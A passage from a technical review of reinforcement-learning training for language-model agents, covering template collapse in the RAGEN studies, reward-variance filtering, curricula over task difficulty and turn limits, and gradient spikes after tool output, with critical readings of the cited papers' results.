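Both RAGEN studies found that reasoning gets shorter during training. In the first, by Wang and colleagues, most of the drop came early, with reasoning on Sokoban falling from 307 tokens to 105 by step 100. Output from models trained to answer without reasoning shrank much less, from 69 tokens to 60 over the whole run.

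*RAGEN-2* reports that reasoning got shorter in all eight of the training runs it plots, which include robot control, navigation and spatial puzzles, and treats this as a visible sign of template collapse. But one of the eight is a Sokoban run that used the reward-variance filter, which is supposed to prevent template collapse.

A simpler explanation is that reasoning barely increased the reward, so training did little to preserve it. In the first study, a Sokoban model trained without reasoning solved 20.7% of the test puzzles, compared with 21.5% for one trained with reasoning. On a version of the game with unfamiliar symbols, the model trained without reasoning did better (26.2% against 18.8%).

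### The signal-to-noise account

*RAGEN-2* explains template collapse by the relative strength of two parts of the update. The task gradient comes from rewards and reflects which attempts were better. The other part comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which don't depend on reward. When the attempts at a prompt earn similar rewards, the task gradient is weak and the other part dominates the update.

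The study supports this with a bound. Let the advantage be an attempt's reward minus the average for its prompt, with no division by the standard deviation. Let $s$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the whole attempt. The task gradient for prompt $x$ is the average of the advantage times $s$, and its size satisfies

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert \le \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s\rVert^2\mid x\big]}$$

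This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average product of two quantities cannot exceed the product of their root-mean-square sizes. The root-mean-square size of the advantage is the standard deviation of the reward. If this standard deviation falls from 5 to 0.1, the upper limit on the task gradient falls by a factor of 50, while the gradients from the KL and entropy terms stay the same.

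The researchers sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the two parts of the gradient for each group. The task gradient grew with reward variance, while the gradient of the KL and entropy terms stayed flat, as the explanation implies.

It is less obvious why those terms should make reasoning less dependent on the task. The entropy bonus could plausibly do so because it rewards varied reasoning within each prompt but doesn't reward keeping the reasoning for different prompts distinct. By the identity above, the change in mutual information equals the change in $H(Z)$ minus the change in $H(Z\mid X)$. If the bonus adds 0.5 to $H(Z\mid X)$ but only 0.3 to $H(Z)$, the mutual information falls by 0.2.

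The KL penalty doesn't fit this account well. It compares the policy with the reference model on the same prompt, so it pulls the reasoning about maze A toward what the reference model would write about maze A. If the reference model's reasoning responded to the task, the penalty should help preserve that. An appendix to *RAGEN-2* proves a version of this, showing that a policy that stays close to its reference on every prompt also keeps similar mutual information. The study's plots agree with the proof, with mutual information staying stable in runs with KL or entropy regularisation and falling in the baseline.

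### What GRPO's division does to the argument

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a step the bound leaves out. For example, if eight attempts at a Sokoban puzzle all fail and each action subtracts 0.1 from the reward, four attempts that used ten actions score −1.0 and four that used nine score −0.9. The mean is −0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are −1 and +1.

In another puzzle, four attempts succeed and earn 10.5 each, while four fail and earn −1.0 each. The mean is 4.75, the standard deviation is 5.75, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantages were 115 times as large as in the previous example, but after it the two groups carry equal weight in the model's update.

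GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so its advantages have a root-mean-square size of 1 in every group that isn't exactly tied, and the bound on the task gradient doesn't depend on reward variance. The argument that near-ties produce weak task gradients therefore holds for PPO, which doesn't divide by this standard deviation, but for GRPO it holds only for exact ties. *RAGEN-2* is inconsistent on this point. Its text describes task gradients that nearly vanish at the lowest variances, while a figure caption describes them as still substantial there. The caption matches what one would expect from GRPO.

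A near-tie can still be harmful under GRPO, for a different reason. Another appendix shows that the error in the gradient estimate has a floor proportional to $\sigma^2/\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the reward variance due to chance. If all the reward differences in a group are due to chance, this ratio is 1, and the model gets a full-size update in a random direction. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) describes the same problem with finely graded rewards, where tiny differences turn into large advantages and destabilise training.

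In Sokoban, however, the same actions always earn the same reward, so $\sigma^2$ is zero and the floor is uninformative for this task, where the filter helped most. The nine-action failures in the example really did earn a higher reward than the ten-action ones. GRPO would learn from that difference at full strength, but it would train the agent to fail in fewer moves.

The problem is much smaller with rewards of 0 and 1. GRPO multiplies reward differences by $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight that contains both rewards, this factor can only lie between 2 and about 3. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports measured averages of 2.84 on prompts labelled unlearnable and 2.43 on easy ones. Extreme amplification requires graded rewards, such as a score with a small penalty per action.

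Of the four algorithms tested, Dr. GRPO gained the least from the filter, an average of 0.8 points over four tasks. Yet the filter should have helped it a lot, because Dr. GRPO is a variant that omits the division, so the original bound applies to it directly.

### What happens without a KL penalty or entropy bonus

If the KL and entropy terms cause template collapse, removing both should remove the cause. A group of attempts that all received exactly the same reward would then contribute nothing to the update, so it could not drive the drift. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a study of single-turn maths training, partly confirms this. It found that the KL term dominated the update on problems where every attempt scored the same.

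Filtering can also help when training uses no KL penalty or entropy bonus. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for single-turn maths, uses neither, and replacing tied groups raised its score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 42 to 50. The paper's explanation is that as the model improves, it gets more prompts right on every attempt, so fewer prompts in each batch contribute to the gradient, which becomes noisier. Replacing tied groups keeps the number of useful prompts constant.

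A successful filter is weak evidence for the signal-to-noise account, because a larger useful batch could also explain the gain. Wang and colleagues found that removing the KL term raised success rates and prolonged stable training. This fits the account, but it could also mean that the term was holding back useful learning. A decisive test would be to set both the KL and entropy coefficients to zero and check whether the mutual information still falls. The main *RAGEN-2* runs keep an entropy bonus of 0.001, so they can't settle the question.

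### Three filters

All three filters need several attempts at each prompt and run after the model has finished them. These filters remove whole prompts, while filters for void turns or overlong episodes remove individual episodes and serve other purposes.

| Filter | What it keeps | Does it refill the batch? |
|---|---|---|
| StarPO-S | A fixed share of prompts, those with the highest standard deviation of reward | No |
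| Top-p by reward variance | The fewest prompts that together hold a set share of the batch's total variance | No |
| DAPO's dynamic sampling | Every prompt with at least one success and one failure | Yes, with new prompts |

*StarPO-S* is the stabilised trainer from the first RAGEN study. On Frozen Lake with PPO, training on all prompts led to collapse at about step 100. Keeping the 75% of prompts with the highest reward variance (six of eight) delayed collapse to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it throughout the run. Wang and colleagues made 25% the default but warned that such a strict filter may not suit every task. Filtering helped GRPO only modestly.

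Besides filtering, StarPO-S removes the KL penalty and loosens the upper limit on the importance ratio, so its total advantage over the original trainer can't be attributed to the filter alone.

*RAGEN-2* uses *top-p filtering*, which it calls SNR-aware filtering, after the signal-to-noise ratio. The method ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps them, starting with the highest, until their variances add up to a set share of the total, usually 90%. For example, if eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 4, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 17, and 90% of that is 15.3. The first three add up to 15 and the fourth brings the sum to 16, so the filter keeps four prompts and drops four.

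The name "Top 90%" is therefore misleading. The study's own appendix describes the setting as keeping 90% of the groups, but on Sokoban it kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of eight. The filter keeps fewer prompts if more of them end in ties as training goes on. A filter that kept a fixed share would continue training on weak prompts once few good ones remained. The model still has to finish all 128 attempts, but updating on fewer of them cut the time per step by 26–41%.

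*Dynamic sampling* removes only problems whose sampled answers all receive the same reward. In *DAPO*, the trainer samples sixteen answers to each problem, discards problems with no correct answers or only correct ones, and draws more problems until it has 512 usable ones. It keeps any problem with between one and fifteen correct answers and does not favor a problem with eight over a problem with one.

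### What filtering gained

*RAGEN-2* compared four algorithms with and without top-p filtering. The figures are peak success rates in per cent during training, measured on 512 test prompts per task.

| Algorithm | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
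| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

Most of the benefit is on Sokoban. Countdown and MetaMathQA had little room to improve. The four changes for GRPO average 2.4 points, although the study's summary column lists 3.7. DAPO already drops prompts whose rollouts all receive the same reward, so its gains suggest that also removing prompts with nearly equal rewards can help.

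The filter also raised peak scores for other models, from 3.3% to 26.2% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Sokoban and from 19.5% to 79.0% for a model that receives the Frozen Lake grid as an image. But peak scores don't show whether training stayed stable, because a run can peak early and then collapse.

The size of the Sokoban gain is uncertain because the study's tables report different results for what appears to be the same model: 23.6%, 28.9% and 38% with the 90% setting, and 12.9%, 15.6% and 17% without a filter. Every filtered result is higher than every unfiltered one, so the improvement is probably real.

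Using more prompts per batch, with fewer attempts at each, worked about as well as filtering. Without filtering, the model trained with 128 different prompts and one attempt at each reached 23.6% on Sokoban, the same score as the filtered model with eight prompts and sixteen attempts at each. Filtering still helped with 32 prompts and four attempts at each, raising the score from 24.2% to 27.4%. Trainers who use PPO should therefore try more prompts per batch first. A single attempt per prompt doesn't work with GRPO, which needs at least two to compute an advantage.

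### The quartile runs

*RAGEN-2* trained four models on Sokoban to test whether reward variance itself matters. At each step, the trainer sorted the eight prompts by reward variance and updated each model on one quarter of them, or two prompts.

| Prompts used | Reward variance | Success rate | Information measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter (Q1) | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter (Q2) | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 |
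| Third quarter (Q3) | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest quarter (Q4) | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 |

The success rate almost halves between the second and third quarters (Q2 and Q3). This is the best evidence that choosing prompts by variance works, because all four runs used the same amount of data. Q4 did slightly better than Q3, although the study describes the decline as monotonic. The gap is one or two test prompts, and the variance ranges overlap, so these two runs are practically repeats of the same condition.

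The runs don't show that the KL and entropy terms caused the poor results. Even if those terms had no effect, the model would learn little from prompts on which every attempt earns the same reward. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the low-variance runs without the terms.

### Where filtering fails

Filtering by reward variance lowered GRPO's performance on Frozen Lake by 3 points in the main comparison and by 5 in a later one with more prompts per step. *RAGEN-2* attributes this to the prompts all having similar reward variances, which led the filter to discard useful data. It suggests checking a single batch before training by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' reward variances by their mean. This ratio was 1.29 and 1.16 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped, and 0.33 in the Frozen Lake setting where it hurt.

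Three settings are too few to set a threshold, but the check takes almost no extra work. Anyone who copies it should confirm what their software is logging, because the study's Frozen Lake variances average 0.54, while a reward of 0 or 1 can't have a variance above 0.29 in a group of eight.

Randomness in the environment also weakens the filter. When the researchers raised the share of random moves in Frozen Lake from 0% to 100%, filtering kept a clear advantage up to 50% but lost it at 80–100%, where attempts differ mainly because of luck. Bandit is the extreme case because rewards still vary widely when the policy picks the risky arm every time. A variance filter would therefore favour a prompt from which the policy has nothing left to learn.

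Variance can't distinguish a sound success from an accidental one either. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, a model earned the reward on a hard geometry problem by writing only the correct answer, "40". DAPO's rule keeps any group with one such success. The other two filters may drop the group, because a single success gives the lowest variance a mixed group can have. But they can keep it when most other groups are tied, and GRPO then gives the lucky attempt a large positive advantage, as it does whenever the group is kept.

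Another experiment in *RAGEN-2* filtered attempts within each prompt instead of removing prompts. It kept the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards, which exaggerates the contrast between them. On Sokoban, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but the information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. This contradicts the idea that better performance accompanies stronger dependence on the task. The paper describes keeping the top eight and bottom eight of sixteen attempts, which would remove none, but its table lists only half the attempts as used. Prompt filtering scored 1.80 on the same information measure, so the measure can't be retrieval accuracy, which can't exceed 1.

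Reward variance may also be the wrong criterion for other choices, such as which stored episodes to reuse. *RSPO* (2026) trained shopping agents partly on episodes from earlier in the run. Choosing these episodes by reward worked significantly better than choosing them from groups with high reward variance.

### The price of refilling the batch

Dynamic sampling needs more episodes per usable group as prompts get harder. With success rate $p$ and groups of eight, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures, and is therefore usable, is $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$. That is 99% at a success rate of 50%, 83% at 20% and only 15% at 2%. At 2%, the trainer has to sample about 54 episodes for each usable group. This may be acceptable for short maths answers. *DAPO* reached the same performance faster with dynamic sampling, and notes that the longest answers usually determine how long a sampling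 round takes anyway. But an agent may need dozens of tool calls per episode, and the trainer has to run all of them before it can tell that a group is unusable.

Filtering by reward variance is also most likely to remove hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO's fixed group size because it steers training toward problems of middling difficulty, and proposes sampling more attempts where successes are rare. Hard prompts are not excluded entirely, however. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, prompts labelled unlearnable still contributed to 2.14 updates per run on average, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts.

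*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling improved the training objective but not accuracy, and required more computation. The paper suggests that the method may remove every correct answer to a prompt and leave the bad ones. DAPO's rule can't do this because it keeps or drops all of a prompt's answers together, so the result may reflect the paper's implementation more than the method.

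*T²PO* (2026) argues that filtering by reward variance doesn't transfer easily to agents, because a single turn has no success rate of its own. It instead resamples turns in which the model's confidence has barely changed since the previous turn. The objection holds for filtering by turn, but filtering by whole episode needs only a final reward. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses episode-level filtering as a baseline on household and shopping tasks, resampling until the rewards differ.

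Some methods try to avoid wasting tied groups, in which every attempt earns the same reward. *Selective Rollout* (2026) monitors attempts in progress and stops groups that seem to be heading for a tie. Stopping early saves the most on long episodes, but a wrong guess can cut off what would have been the first success on a hard task. Another method, RL-ZVP, as described in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026), keeps tied groups and gives their tokens a positive advantage if all attempts succeeded and a negative one if all failed. The size of the advantage depends on each token's entropy.

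## Choosing task difficulty and episode length

Filtering by reward variance discards episodes after the trainer has run them. The trainer can avoid some of this waste by choosing tasks the model sometimes solves, and by holding back long episodes until the model can learn from them. A *curriculum* orders training from easier tasks to harder ones, or from fewer allowed turns to more.

### How success shrinks with length

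Suppose each turn succeeds independently with probability 0.95, and one failed turn makes the whole episode fail. A 10-turn task then succeeds $0.95^{10}\approx 60\%$ of the time, and a 50-turn task succeeds only 7.7% of the time. Eight attempts at the 50-turn task all fail with probability $(1-0.077)^8\approx 0.53$. If rewards are 0 or 1, about 53% of the groups of eight attempts at this task therefore provide no learning signal for GRPO.

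| Success per turn | 10-turn task | 50-turn task | Groups of eight with no success, 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 96% |
| 95% | 60% | 7.7% | 53% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 3% |

The table shows why starting with short tasks can help. If practice on them raises the success rate per turn from 95% to 98%, nearly every group on the 50-turn task becomes useful.

Real errors are not independent, however. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school maths problems so that each answer fed into the next. Their 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which answered in a single response without tools, solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 56.8% of chains of three and 39% of chains of five, but it solved only 20.1% and 3.6%. The researchers suggest that long chains require extra skills that single problems don't teach, such as keeping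 track of intermediate values.

Agents can also do better than the calculation predicts, because they can often repeat a failed search or repair a broken script. Trainers should measure success at several lengths instead of extrapolating from one.

### Easy, hard and mixed tasks

A curriculum based on task difficulty requires a way to grade tasks. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) sorts household tasks by whether the best solution takes up to four steps, five to seven, or more than seven. *WebRL* (2025), an earlier system for web agents, used a self-generated curriculum in which the set of tasks evolved during training.

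Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, graded travel-planning requests by their constraints. An easy request typically has only a budget limit, while a hard one adds requirements for transport, meals and accommodation. They started with a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned from example solutions and succeeded on 12.2% of the test requests. They then trained it with GRPO on four sets of 1,000 requests, with eight attempts per request.

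| Training requests | Meets all common-sense rules | Meets all user constraints | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 79.7% | 46.9% | 45.3% |
| Medium only | 69.2% | 49.0% | 41.1% |
| Hard only | 48.4% | 47.2% | 25.9% |
| Mixed, 4:3:3 | 83.0% | 51.0% | 49.9% |

The success rate of the model trained only on hard tasks more than doubled from its starting point, although Wu and colleagues describe the result as a catastrophic collapse. The model learned less than it could have, but it didn't lose an ability it already had. It met the user constraints about as often as the model trained only on easy tasks, and fell behind mainly on common-sense rules, such as keeping the itinerary consistent.

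This comparison covers the choice of tasks but not their order. Motwani and colleagues tested order by training in five stages of 200 steps each, with chains of one problem in the first stage and five in the last. Accuracy rose from 6.7% to 18.8% on chains of four and from 3.6% to 9.8% on chains of five. They report no gains on long chains from training only on single problems, only on chains of five, or on a uniform mix of lengths, even when the mix used equal compute.

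Accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.6% to 9.2% by the end of the fourth stage, before the model had trained on any chains of that length. The final stage added only 0.6 points. With groups of eight attempts, the rise from 3.6% to 9.2% would cut the share of groups with no success from 75% to 46%.

Mixing task difficulties worked best for Wu and colleagues but failed in *h1*. A plausible reason is that their travel agent could already complete some tasks and received partial credit early in training, while the maths model in *h1* was rewarded only for the final answer. A mixed set is a sensible default when the model already succeeds at every difficulty level, but ordering tasks by difficulty matters more when it almost never succeeds at the hardest level.

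### Raising the turn limit in stages

A trainer can also keep the tasks the same and change how many turns the agent may take. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ScalingInter-RL, which raises the turn limit at preset training steps. The schedule depends on the planned length of the run, not on whether the agent has mastered the current stage.

Xi and colleagues compared a schedule that raises the turn limit in stages with fixed limits of five and ten turns on a search task. The ten-turn run earned more reward at first but soon collapsed, while the five-turn run was steadier and levelled off. The staged run started slowly but ended with the highest reward. They found that agents given many turns from the start tended to fall into redundant reasoning and unproductive actions.

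Staging also modestly raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's final scores in all five environments. The score rose from 34.0% to 38.3% on search and from 50.5% to 57.0% on simulated science experiments. On WebArena, a set of website tasks, the results table shows an increase from 22% to 26%, apparently a difference of two tasks out of fifty. But the paper's text gives an unstaged score of 16% and a gain of more than 10%, so the size of that improvement is unclear.

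Long episodes can cause problems early in training for reasons other than a shortage of successes. *TCOD* (2026) studied distillation in which a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on episodes the student generates, so the student gets a training signal even when every attempt fails. Over many turns, the KL divergence between student and teacher still rose and the task completion rate collapsed. The paper attributes this to errors that compound as each turn adds to the history. Its remedy is to start with short trajectories and gradually lengthen them.

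In *SimpleTIR*, Xue and colleagues began training with at most five turns of code execution and 16K tokens of response. They raised the limits to ten turns and 24K tokens when the average response length levelled off. The ten-turn run resumed from step 200 of the five-turn run, so it started with a policy that could already use the interpreter.

Average length is easy to monitor as a trigger for extending the limit, but it can level off because the agent has mastered the task, is running into the limit, or has started reasoning repetitively. It therefore makes sense to check success and the share of truncated episodes before extending the limit. Xue and colleagues report a clear benefit from going from one turn to five. They didn't compare the extension with a run that allowed ten turns from the start, so their results don't show that staging was necessary.

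The same approach works with clock time. *KLong* (2026) trained agents on very long tasks in successive stages labelled two, four and six hours.

### Setting the limit from successful episodes

Preset schedules can keep raising the limit after extra turns have stopped helping. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, set it from the lengths of recent successful episodes instead. Their rule is

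$$K_{t+1}=0.9K_t+0.1\,(P_{90}+10)$$

where $K_t$ is the turn limit at step $t$ and $P_{90}$ is the length within which 90% of the last 100 successes finished. If the limit is 15 and $P_{90}$ is 12, the target is 22 and the next limit is 15.7. If the limit is 50 and $P_{90}$ is 20, the target is 30 and the limit falls to 48. The limit can therefore shrink as well as grow.

Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were trained using GRPO for 200 steps. The tasks came from AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and BFCL, a test of function calling. The table gives average success rates over eight attempts per task.

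| Turn limit | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% (unstable) | 64.1% |
| 15, 20, 30, then 50 | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Linear rise from 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Set from successes | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

The four-stage schedule did worse than both fixed limits on BFCL with the smaller model, so staging can hurt when the schedule doesn't suit the task. A fixed limit of 50 helped on AppWorld but hurt on BFCL. Zhang and colleagues marked only one of those runs as unstable, which suggests that a long limit can lower performance without an obvious collapse.

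The adaptive rule scored highest in every column, but the comparison omits a well-chosen fixed limit. In a separate sweep of fixed limits with the 7-billion-parameter model, reward on AppWorld levelled off between 30 and 60 turns, so a fixed limit of 30 might have come close to the adaptive rule. On BFCL, reward in the sweep was about the same at every limit from 20 to 50, which is hard to reconcile with the unstable run at 50.

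The rule also can't adjust the limit until the agent succeeds, so if the initial limit is too short for the agent to finish any task, the limit never changes. The limit would rise if successful episodes gradually filled with needless turns, so trainers should still watch for the rising turn counts described earlier.

### Attempts per prompt and actions per turn

Wang and colleagues tested two related settings by training on Sokoban and evaluating on other puzzles. They kept the batch size fixed, so four attempts per prompt meant 32 distinct prompts instead of the usual eight.

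Four attempts per prompt generalised best. The model solved 25.4% of Sokoban puzzles with unfamiliar symbols and 21.5% of Frozen Lake puzzles, compared with 21.5% and 19.5% with sixteen attempts. On ordinary Sokoban, every setting from one to 32 attempts scored between 19.5% and 21.1%. With 256 test prompts, most of these differences are small enough to be noise. The clearest difference is on Frozen Lake, where the model solved 12.5% of puzzles with one or two attempts per prompt.

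In the other experiment, they varied how many game moves the agent could make in a turn.

| Maximum actions per turn | Sokoban | New symbols | Larger Sokoban | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 1.2% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 28.1% | 25.8% | 6.3% | 21.1% |
| 6 | 33.6% | 31.6% | 6.6% | 18.4% |
| 7 | 22.3% | 28.5% | 3.9% | 19.5% |

Allowing five or six actions per turn worked better than allowing one on every task, and better than allowing seven on most tasks. An agent with five turns and one action per turn can make only five moves. That may be too few to solve some puzzles, which would explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline at seven actions to noisy transitions and diluted reward. Noise in the environment can't explain the decline in Sokoban, where moves have no random outcomes. The experiments measured final success and generalisation, so they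 don't show which setting delays collapse.

### Narrowing and forgetting

An agent trained on a curriculum may overfit to each stage or forget earlier ones. *h1* provides some evidence against forgetting. Accuracy on chains of two was 56.2% after the second stage and 58.5% after the fifth, even though the later stages trained on longer chains. Those tasks were closely related single-turn maths problems, and an agent that moves between different tools might forget more.

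Longer training horizons can make an agent worse at stopping when a task is done. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained with different horizons. On one easy task, the model trained with an 8K horizon succeeded in five of eight attempts and the 16K model in three. On another, the 16K model often wrote a working script, then broke it while fixing a minor formatting problem. Eight attempts are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but breaking a working script is a specific enough failure to test for.

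Training on narrow data can also hurt performance on other tasks, even without a curriculum. When Wu and colleagues doubled the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 travel requests, success on travel planning rose only from 49.9% to 50.8%, while average accuracy on seven question-answering sets fell from 35.0% to 32.2%. Reordering the requests wouldn't address that loss. A practical precaution is to keep some easy tasks in every later stage, and to test on a fixed set of easy tasks and a few tasks from outside the training domain.

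### Prevention or delay

A curriculum can prevent failures caused by tasks that are too hard or episodes that are too long for the current policy. It doesn't remove the other causes of collapse, and short episodes alone don't prevent it, since the Echo Trap occurred even in the single-turn Bandit task.

Motwani and colleagues argue that each new stage restores exploration and lets training continue for up to five times as many steps. This is good evidence that stages delay collapse, but it doesn't show what happens after the last one. Collapse can come late in training, as the premature entropy collapse in *Long-MDR* did. To show that a curriculum prevents collapse, a trainer would need to hold the staged run at its final turn limit for at least as long as a fixed-limit run takes to fail, and repeat both runs with several random seeds.

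## Gradient spikes after tool output

Xue and colleagues trace the gradient spikes in their multi-turn maths runs to the unfamiliar interpreter output described earlier. In their account, this output leaves the model less certain about what to write next, so the model sometimes samples a very improbable token. That token and the next tool reply both stay in the context, which makes the next turn even less predictable. After a few turns the model writes nonsense and the episode fails. The update then lowers the probability of many tokens that were already improbable, which produces the spikes.

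In one of their examples, the model was solving a competition problem about circles packed into a triangle. It ran a script that returned a fraction whose numerator and denominator each had sixteen digits. The model wrote that the calculation seemed too complex, tried a simpler approach, and drifted into strings such as "sum ratio sorts in idlegate ration". The example fits the account, but the model's prose was muddled before it ran the script, so the fraction can't be the only cause.

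### The gradient from a single token

Proposition 3.1 in the paper gives the size of the gradient with respect to the *logits*, the raw scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities. For a sampled token $c$ at position $t$ of episode $i$,

$$\lVert\nabla_{z_t}J\rVert_2=\frac{m_{i,t}}{\sum_j m_{i,j}}\;\rho_{i,t}\;g_{i,t}\;\lvert\hat A_i\rvert\;\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_j P(j)^2}$$

where $z_t$ is the vector of logits and $P$ is the current policy's distribution over the next token.

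| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $m_{i,t}/\sum_j m_{i,j}$ | The token's share of the episode's loss; zero for tool output | 0 to 1 |
| $\rho_{i,t}$ | Importance ratio | 0 to $1/\pi_{\text{old}}$ |
| $g_{i,t}$ | Whether the clip lets the gradient through | 0 or 1 |
| $\lvert\hat A_i\rvert$ | Size of the advantage | Up to 2.65 for groups of eight with rewards of 0 or 1 |
| Square root | How far the policy is from certainty about $c$ | 0 to 1.41 |

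The square root is the length of the gradient of $\log P(c)$ with respect to the logits. Its entries are $1-P(c)$ for token $c$ and $-P(j)$ for every other token $j$. If $P(c)$ is 0.9 and the remaining probability is spread over many tokens, the length is about 0.1. If $P(c)$ is close to zero, the length is about 1 when no other token dominates and 1.41 when one other token has nearly all the probability. An improbable token therefore produces a gradient ten to fourteen times as large as a token with a probability of 0.9, even when its ratio is 1.

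That factor can keep gradients high, but it can't make them explode because it never exceeds 1.41. Only the importance ratio can grow large enough to do that. If a token was sampled with probability 0.5, its probability can at most double, so its ratio can't exceed 2. For a token sampled with probability 0.000001, the limit is a million.

The proposition describes the gradient with respect to the logits, but trainers log the norm of the gradient with respect to the weights. Backpropagation carries the logit gradients through the network and sums their contributions over many tokens, and these contributions can reinforce or cancel each other. A very large logit gradient is therefore a likely cause of a spike in the logged norm, but the formula doesn't prove that it caused any particular spike.

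### Why PPO's clip lets the spike through

Suppose the model sampled a token with probability 0.000001, and its probability has since risen to 0.0001. The ratio of the new probability to the old one is 100. Such a rise can happen even in a failed episode, because updates on other text change the same weights, and Xue and colleagues make four passes over each batch. Differences between the sampling and training software can also change the ratio, even before the first update.

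Xue and colleagues clip the ratio at 1.28 from above. With the advantages from the earlier group of two successes and six failures, the two terms are:

| Episode | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | +1.73 | 173 | 2.21 | 2.21 | None |
| Failed | −0.58 | −58 | −0.74 | −58 | Full, with the ratio of 100 |

As in the earlier clipping example, the clip stops the gradient only in the successful episode, where $g$ is 0. In the failed episode, $g$ is 1 and the gradient keeps the full factor of 100.

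Before division by episode length, the failed token contributes at least 58 to the gradient. An ordinary token in the same episode, with probability 0.9 and ratio 1, contributes about 0.058. The failed token therefore contributes as much as about 1,000 ordinary tokens, although the model would now choose it only once in 10,000 tries.

### How well the evidence supports the cause

The main evidence that tool feedback contributes to the instability is that the single-turn runs mentioned earlier were smooth. In those runs, the model wrote one response with an optional code block and never had to continue from the interpreter's output. The single-turn runs also reached higher scores than the multi-turn runs.

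But the multi-turn runs also had longer contexts and more chances to make a mistake. A cleaner test would keep the number of turns the same and reword the tool output in more familiar language. Low probability on the tool's tokens also doesn't show that the model found the output hard to use. The digits of a long calculation are hard to predict, but they can be easy to use once they are in the context. The next section covers a rival explanation, in which the instability starts with updates that make correct actions less likely.

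### Removing episodes with void turns

Xue and colleagues noticed that the nonsense in their plotted episode came after a turn that made no progress. This was a *void turn*, which in their setting is a turn with neither a complete code block nor a final answer. Such a turn may contain only part of a script or repetitive text, or it may end early because the model happened to sample the end-of-sequence token.

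SimpleTIR checks every turn of every trajectory before the update. If it finds a void turn, it masks the whole trajectory, including any good turns at the start. In the formula above, $m_{i,t}$ becomes zero for every token of that trajectory, whatever the ratio or advantage, which keeps the improbable tokens out of the gradient. Masking also avoids penalizing a correct first turn for a void fourth turn. Xue and colleagues believe such penalties would push the model back toward single-turn answers.

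They compared the filter with four alternatives, all starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. The table gives each method's highest score within 1,000 gradient steps.

| Training method | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask trajectories with void turns | 50.5 | 88.4 |
| No filter | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Filter by low token probability | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Filter by high importance ratio | 26.3 | 75.0 |
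| Stop at a void turn but keep the episode in the loss | 26.1 | 77.3 |

Training on text alone, without an interpreter, reached 22.1 on AIME24, a set of competition problems. SimpleTIR's widely quoted rise from 22.1 to 50.5 therefore combines the benefits of the tool and the filter, although the tool gave no benefit without the filter. ZeroTIR, also trained from an unaligned 7-billion-parameter base model, reached 39.6 using different stabilising techniques. SimpleTIR's lead of about 11 points over ZeroTIR is a fairer estimate of its advantage over a competent alternative than its 30-point lead over the unfiltered run.

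The filters' failure is surprising because they target the quantities in Proposition 3.1. Xue and colleagues attribute it to thresholds that are hard to tune and credit assignment that remains wrong. Low probability is also a poor sign of a bad token, so a simple cutoff can remove useful tokens along with irrelevant ones. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) distinguishes useful low-probability tokens such as "Wait", which can start a new line of reasoning, from irrelevant ones such as "also".

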